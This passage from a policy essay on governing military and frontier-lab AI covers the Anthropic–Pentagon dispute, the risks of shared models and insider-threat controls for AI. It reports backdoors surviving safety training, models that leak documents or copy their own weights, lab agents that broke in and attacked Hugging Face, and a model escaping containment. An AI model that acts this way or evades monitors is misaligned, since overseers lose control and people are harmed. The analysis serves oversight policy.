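| Safeguards for the public | Commercial Claude refused some requests from a US health agency in 2025 | Users of the commercial version |
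| Local data | An out-of-date target database | One organisation |

Faults from the original training don't always survive fine-tuning. In one experiment described earlier, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress one kind of misalignment, but in another experiment, backdoors survived later safety training. The same fault can also do much more harm in one setting than in another. If training leaves a model too eager to agree with its users, it may praise a student's weak essay or support an intelligence analyst's wrong guess about the enemy. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) raises the second danger.

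### Ten users and one fault

Suppose ten organisations use AI, and each has a 10% chance of a serious fault in a given year. On average, one organisation a year has a fault, whether they use ten unrelated models or share one. But if they share one, several organisations are more likely to have faults at the same time.

| | Ten models with independent faults | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of organisations with a fault | 1 | 1 |
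| Chance that none has a fault | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that at least five do | 0.16% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten do | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Sharing a model makes most years better but the bad years much worse. This matters most if the organisations rely on one another for help, as the neighbouring grid operators described earlier do.

Real cases fall between the two columns. A flaw in a shared model may not affect every user, and models from different companies aren't fully independent, because developers train them on much of the same public text.

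### How much the Pentagon shares with the public

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, opened in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 1.7 million users, more than 42% of the US defence workforce, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). Users had created 100,000 custom agents and processed 11 million documents. The essay's author works for Google Public Sector, which helped to build the platform. The essay calls these users "active", but another account describes them as unique users since the launch, which would include people who tried it once.

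At the end of August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which can both handle sensitive but unclassified data (Impact Level 5). Commercial models also run on classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cleared more vendors for classified networks in May 2026 and by June was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude.

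Sharing a model with the public can make it safer for the military if civilians use it first and find its faults. Google removed that advantage when it released Gemini 3.5 Flash to both the public and the Pentagon on 19 May. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models would preserve only a little of it.

The military versions can often do less than the civilian ones. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil couldn't read the official's inbox, and other programs couldn't call its models. The official also complained that they couldn't build agents. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 100,000 agents, unless most of them are simple assistants that can't act on other systems. These limits frustrate staff, but they also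 restrict what a misaligned model could do.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

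On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that Anthropic then raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how its technology had been used. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running.

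Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

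Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

The war with Iran began the next day. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, which meant the armed forces could keep using the model in the war while the government called its maker a security risk. Kane and Chaudhry write that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to help produce targets.

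Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon relied on two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract, but they did not reach an agreement. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage the military's AI purchases during a war.

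The courts then reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under the older law and found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader 2018 law.

The Pentagon planned to remove Claude by the end of August but missed that date because so many systems used it, according to Jeong (2026), who summarised a BBC report for a Korean news site. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that a bipartisan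 group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing. The case was still open in November, with no settlement.

### Who should set the limits

Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's model, Claude, was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He presented both limits as based on knowledge of how the models fail, not as a judgement on military operations. A developer sees failures that no single customer would, so its view on reliability deserves weight. But whether surveillance law is adequate is a political question, and a company has no special authority to answer it.

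The Pentagon's argument is about authority and dependability. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026) argues more practically in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military can't rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Michael says Anthropic told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If so, the arrangement would have been unworkable in an emergency such as an incoming drone attack.

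The courts considered the narrower question of whether Anthropic might interfere with Claude. Michael first said the company could alter the model or shut it off during an operation. But deployed copies of Claude do not change, and Anthropic can't reach them. The government then argued that Anthropic could train unwanted behaviour into the next version. Lin saw no reason to suspect secret sabotage by a company that stated its terms openly, and noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

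The appeals court found the government's fear reasonable. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use an old one forever. The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter under the 2018 law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered "honest and upfront" restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

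The majority's point about new versions applies to every supplier, since all of them can change a model's behaviour by retraining it. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Replacing Claude with models from three other companies ends a contract dispute without making the Pentagon's AI more predictable.

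### Treating misaligned models as insiders

The memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* compares a misaligned model to an untrustworthy employee and proposes extending the government's insider-threat protections to AI models. The US definition of insider threats covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so nobody would have to prove that a model had intentions. But many of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models.

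The memo compares behaviour that researchers have seen in tests with familiar insider offences. A model that secretly sent classified documents to a journalist would be leaking, and one that copied its own weights to an outside server might be stealing government property. The memo acknowledges that models may not behave this way in real use.

It recommends that agencies test each model adversarially in conditions that resemble its actual job, then monitor it continuously and be able to block its actions. They should also add controls that would limit the damage if the model evaded both the tests and the monitor. Suspicious behaviour would lead to a formal review, and the model could lose its access, as an employee can lose a security clearance. As the court described it, Claude Gov's monitor would not have been enough, because it could score a dangerous prompt but not stop what followed.

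The memo goes too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Copies of a model may work in hundreds of offices, all with the same flaw, whereas a corrupt official works in only one. Suspending the model would stop the work of every copy. The threat of prison also deters some people but presumably no models. But models are easier to check in some ways, because testers can present the same temptation 10,000 times and re-run an incident from the middle, as Anthropic did after its break-ins.

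*The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) argues that the largest risk is human carelessness rather than a misaligned model. People often disclose more to a chatbot than to another person, and military enthusiasts have repeatedly posted restricted material on a video-game forum to win arguments about weapons. With 1.7 million users, it is almost certain that some will leak secrets, whereas most evidence of models doing so comes from experiments. That is a good reason to deal with careless users first, but some measures would help with both problems. For example, a record of which documents went to which model could expose a careless officer or a misbehaving agent.

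### What sharing does to the ranking

When a fault comes from a shared model, either the laboratory or the armed forces can catch it. Suppose a laboratory misses 20% of dangerous flaws before release, and military testers miss half of those that remain. Then 10% of the flaws get through, and halving either miss rate would halve that share. Ranking the two settings is not much help in this case. Better checks at the laboratory would also protect hospitals and banks. However, military testers might miss the same flaws as the laboratory, because both use similar tests.

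The ranking still matters for faults that defence and civilian users do not share. The outdated database entry behind the Minab strike, for example, did not come from an AI laboratory. The armed forces also decide whether a model may help choose targets, however carefully it was trained.

Sharing a model can spread faults, but it also lets users warn one another about them. Suppose each of the ten organisations in the earlier example has a 20% chance of finding a fault before it does harm. If they use separate models, an average of 0.8 organisations a year suffer harm. If they share a model and warn one another, the chance that at least one finds the fault is 89%, and the average falls to about 0.1. This assumes they test in different ways and are free to share what they find. A military user may have to keep a fault secret, and Anthropic could not see Claude Gov's prompts, so warnings would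 probably pass more easily from civilians to the military than in the other direction.

A warning helps only if users can act on it. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon must then test. The Pentagon could instead switch to another company's model, but the removal of Claude shows how long that can take. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon took about seven months, although Michael said in September that Maven had switched "months ago". The Pentagon was fighting a war and had no evidence that Claude was malfunctioning, so it would presumably act faster in an emergency. But commanders who depend on a model might be tempted to keep using it even after learning of a dangerous flaw.

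Having several suppliers makes it easier to switch. Michael told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake, mainly because the model might have fallen behind its competitors. Using more than one model could also improve safety. If the ten organisations were split equally between two models with independent faults, the chance that all ten would fail in a year would drop from 10% to 1%. The chance that at least five would fail would rise from 10% to 19%, so the arrangement works best if staff can quickly switch to the unaffected model. They could also compare the two models' answers, much as officers checked false missile warnings against separate sensors in 1979 and 1980, but this would not reveal a falsehood that both models had learned from the same web pages.

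## Where governance effort does most good

An additional official, legislator or dollar may do more good in a lower-stakes setting if many people are already working on the highest-stakes one, or if extra work there would change very little.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, compares problems in terms of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much harm a problem does, and tractability is how much of that harm extra effort would prevent. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already gets. It matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually take the easiest steps. One can multiply the three:

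Loss prevented by an extra $1 million = L × t × g

L is the expected yearly loss, t is the share of that loss that 1% more spending would prevent, and g is the percentage by which $1 million would increase current spending. The expected losses in the table come from the invented example used earlier, and the other inputs are also invented.

| | Laboratories' internal agents | Targeting systems |
|---|---|---|
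| Expected yearly loss (L) | $5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Current yearly spending on prevention | $500 million | $40 million |
| Share of the loss that 1% more spending prevents (t) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Percentage that $1 million adds to spending (g) | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Loss prevented by an extra $1 million | $1 million | $6 million |

Expected loss is about four times as high in the laboratories as in targeting, but the next $1 million would prevent six times as much harm if spent on targeting. This advantage shrinks as the targeting budget grows. If each 1% increase in that budget continued to prevent $2.4 million of loss, another $1 million would prevent the same amount of harm in either setting once the targeting budget reached $240 million.

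The result also depends heavily on tractability, the hardest input to estimate. Suppose commanders mostly ignored the extra work, so that 1% more spending prevented only 0.03% of the loss. The next $1 million would then prevent about $900,000 in losses, and the laboratories would be the better choice. A setting may be neglected because people have tried and found that nothing works.

The setting where someone can do the most good may also depend on their skills. An engineer who can find flaws in a model's training may be of little use in diplomatic negotiations in Geneva.

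### Rules for military AI

Broad AI laws mostly leave out the armed forces. The EU's AI Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore still covers a model on sale to European civilians if an army uses it too, but it doesn't govern what the army does with the model. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights leaves out national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security.

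International agreements on military AI are voluntary. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. Under it, states should test their systems and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar texts, but support has fallen. About 60 countries backed the 2024 Seoul text, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

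The talks most likely to produce a treaty are those on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for negotiations on "an instrument", while five voted against and nine abstained, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so each has a veto in practice, and they have not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

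The members met in Geneva in November and did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war was enough. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

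Many states support a treaty, but their support is less firm than the October vote suggests. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, but JURIST describes those states as either supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. Even a strong treaty would probably leave out decision-support systems such as Maven, because a person formally approves each strike. Diplomats have therefore spent over a decade on autonomous weapons, which are spreading more slowly than decision-support systems.

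The most detailed military proposal is in the draft of the annual US defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft would write into law the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons, which rests on a directive. Systems would need a way for people to intervene or shut them down, and would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

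The draft also bans AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out the ban on AI choosing nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had wanted. It encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The rules will be binding only if Congress passes them and the president signs them. The draft relies on the operational test office to check that systems work against a determined enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Restoring the funding may be one of the better uses of additional money, since the office already exists and its budget is small by Pentagon standards.

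### Rules for frontier laboratories

The EU's AI Act is the most extensive binding law on general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. But most duties begin only when a company puts a model on the European market. The Act's preamble also excludes models a company uses only internally, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others.

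California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to give the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report certain serious incidents within 15 days. The law doesn't let the state forbid the use of a dangerous model.

The main federal measure is an accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The lack of binding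 rules was deliberate, since the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to measure the companies against.

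Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but by then the company would already have been using the model internally for months. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see internal use. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

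| Measure | Binding? | Reaches internal deployment? | Reaches classified military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Yes | Mostly not | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, through reports to the state | Not directly |
| White House accord | No | Possibly, through companies' own controls | Not specifically |
| Bills to regulate frontier AI | If enacted | Most clearly the SAFE AI Act | Not their main purpose |
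| Council of Europe convention | On countries that ratify it | Not specifically | No |
| Political Declaration and REAIM texts | No | No | Yes, in principle |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Undecided | No | Probably only autonomous weapons |
| Senate committee's military rules | If enacted | No | Yes |

AI laboratories are subject to more binding law than armed forces are, but very little of it applies while only the company can use a model.

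### A survey of national security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners and experts about these risks. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. The think tank invited 350 people, found through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered each $150. Of those who answered, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already worry about AI.

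Respondents most often named deliberate misuse by adversaries among their top three threats (72%), followed by automated disinformation (51%). People gradually handing control to AI tied for third (39%). The most common military worry, which 62% placed in their top three, was that AI would speed up operations beyond what commanders can control.

The median respondent estimated a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Only 26% saw a chance of 10% or more that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people by 2050. Many respondents apparently expect a loss of control that kills far fewer people, or they interpreted the question about control broadly. Of the 56 who both estimated the risk of this catastrophe and stated the most risk society should accept, 61% gave an estimate at or above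 their own limit.

Agreement was strongest on nuclear weapons, with 96% saying that humans must make any decision to use them. Smaller majorities wanted to rule out lethal autonomous action without human authorisation (56%) and the use of AI in mass surveillance (52%). Most respondents (61%) wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. But respondents rated international coordination the least effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, so they may want treaties without expecting them to achieve much.

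Respondents ranked testing and evaluation first among the ways to reduce that risk. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report its support as both 74% and 79%, but it ranks first with either figure. Respondents also complained that the government cannot test models independently and has to trust companies' claims. Asked whether operators could detect and correct an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, 48% said it depended entirely on how people had set up the system. This is a mildly encouraging sign that the problem is tractable, because people can improve that setup.

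The survey can't settle whether to start with armed forces or laboratories, because it closed on 15 July 2026, a day before the attack on Hugging Face became public. Respondents had seen months of news about AI in the Iran war but knew almost nothing about the year's most serious laboratory failures.

### Armed forces first

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues for putting military AI first because armed forces are already adopting AI while AI researchers often concentrate on superintelligence, and because arms control has reduced catastrophic dangers before. During the Cold War, rivals limited missile defences and eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles because both sides gained.

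Governments can give orders to their own armed forces more easily than to companies. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, which gives it a regular chance to pass rules for the Pentagon. Many AI laws exclude defence, so a modest rule might fill a large gap. Decision support looks especially neglected, because it falls outside both the Geneva talks and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

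One of the paper's proposals is to monitor the computing power that states use for military AI while leaving civilian developers alone. This suits separate military systems better than shared ones. If an army adapts a commercial model, nearly all the computing power will have gone into the civilian version, so inspectors who counted only military computing would miss it.

### Laboratories first

Rules for AI laboratories need to change what only a handful of companies do, and they can protect everyone who uses those companies' models. They may also have a deadline, because if a future model could escape permanently, rules that arrived a year too late would do little good. Better checks on targeting would still save lives whenever they came. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, 18 months would bring as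 much progress as three years used to.

In August, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies signed a letter, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, warning that development could outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

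The break-ins of 2026 made laboratories less neglected. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Such attention often fades, which may be a reason to legislate quickly. But American law has limited reach. *Wired* reported in August that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had also escaped containment, which neither the White House accord nor SB 53 would have prevented.

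### Measures that serve both

Some measures would help whichever setting deserves priority. The best developed is a bill that Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) proposed in October 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes it as a way to use the Pentagon's purchasing power to enforce safety standards before Congress passes broader AI laws.

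The bill covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. They would have to disclose who can access their models' weights and training, and any cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took autonomous actions nobody had requested. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident such as stolen weights, and seven days to report worrying behaviour by a model after finding it material. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

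This would give the military warnings from the laboratories, where faults in shared models often appear first. It would do less to help the laboratories notice those faults. Anthropic found its January break-in only in August, so the seven-day deadline would not have started running until then. OpenAI went public a day after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but that discovery came more than three weeks after its first alarm. If the deadline runs from discovery, companies have an incentive to look less carefully unless the law also requires monitoring.

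The reports would go to the Pentagon, so a hospital using the same model might hear nothing. A supplier also can't report what it can't see, such as prompts on a classified network. The Senate committee's incident repository could cover what suppliers can't see. Linking the repository to the supplier reports would let investigators check whether a strange recommendation in a headquarters and a strange action in a laboratory came from the same flaw, although someone would have to remove the secrets first.

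Evaluating models before deployment could serve both settings too, if "deployment" included a company's own use. A government team could test a model before the model began work on its successor, then use the same methods, with realistic military tasks, to test the military version. This would address the practitioners' complaint about relying on companies' claims, but it would need skilled staff, whom governments find hard to hire.

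Specialised measures can prevent more loss than shared ones. In the invented example, $1 million spent on a specialised measure prevents $1 million of loss at the laboratories or $6 million in targeting. A shared measure half as effective in each setting would prevent $3.5 million, less than spending on targeting alone. It would have to be about 86% as effective in both settings to do better. A shared measure appeals mainly to someone who doesn't trust the estimates, because it is the safer choice.

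### Whether states will bind their own forces

Sceptics can point to a long record of states refusing or abandoning limits on their armed forces. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Five European countries that border Russia have left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. States evidently give up limits they once accepted when they feel threatened.

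Limits on military AI would also be hard to verify. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a similar permitted one by measuring the neutrons its warheads gave off. No comparable measurement exists for an AI model. The closer precedent may be the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system, partly because the same research serves peaceful and military purposes. AI research also serves both, and software is easier to copy and hide than a biological laboratory.

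This is a strong argument against expecting a verified treaty on military AI soon, but it applies much less to rules that a country adopts for itself. The Pentagon can record its own near misses without inspecting Chinese data centres, and a system that American officers can shut down is useful to them whatever China does. The Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted rules based largely on a Democratic bill, which suggests that such measures can win support from both parties. They are easiest to pass when they sacrifice little military advantage, so limits on speed or autonomy will be harder.

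States can also reduce risk without formal limits, for example by warning each other about tests or agreeing how to communicate after an accident. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials resumed talks about AI in May 2026. An agreement to quickly explain drone malfunctions might prevent a war even if neither side could inspect the other's software.

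### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

Another objection, similar to Biddle's complaint about rogue AI, is that fear of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants shown headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

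This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, but it concerns public opinion, not how legislators divide their time or money.

Kritski and Almeida argue that fear has often helped to create good rules. They cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments agreed on partly because scientists and health organisations had raised the alarm. Their examples are all successes, though, so they can't show how often fear fails to produce good rules. The Biological Weapons Convention also shows that fear can lead to a ban with no way to enforce it.

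The Senate committee's draft suggests a subtler kind of crowding out, in which legislators can easily ban the most frightening use of AI because nobody was planning it, then claim progress without restricting the uses that are spreading. The draft forbids AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, a use that almost every practitioner in the survey opposes and no American leader seems to want. It leaves out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which might have changed what the military does.

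Well-chosen rules can avoid much of this competition. Records of how a system selected its targets would help investigators explain a strike on a school, and could also reveal that a model had begun to pursue an objective of its own.
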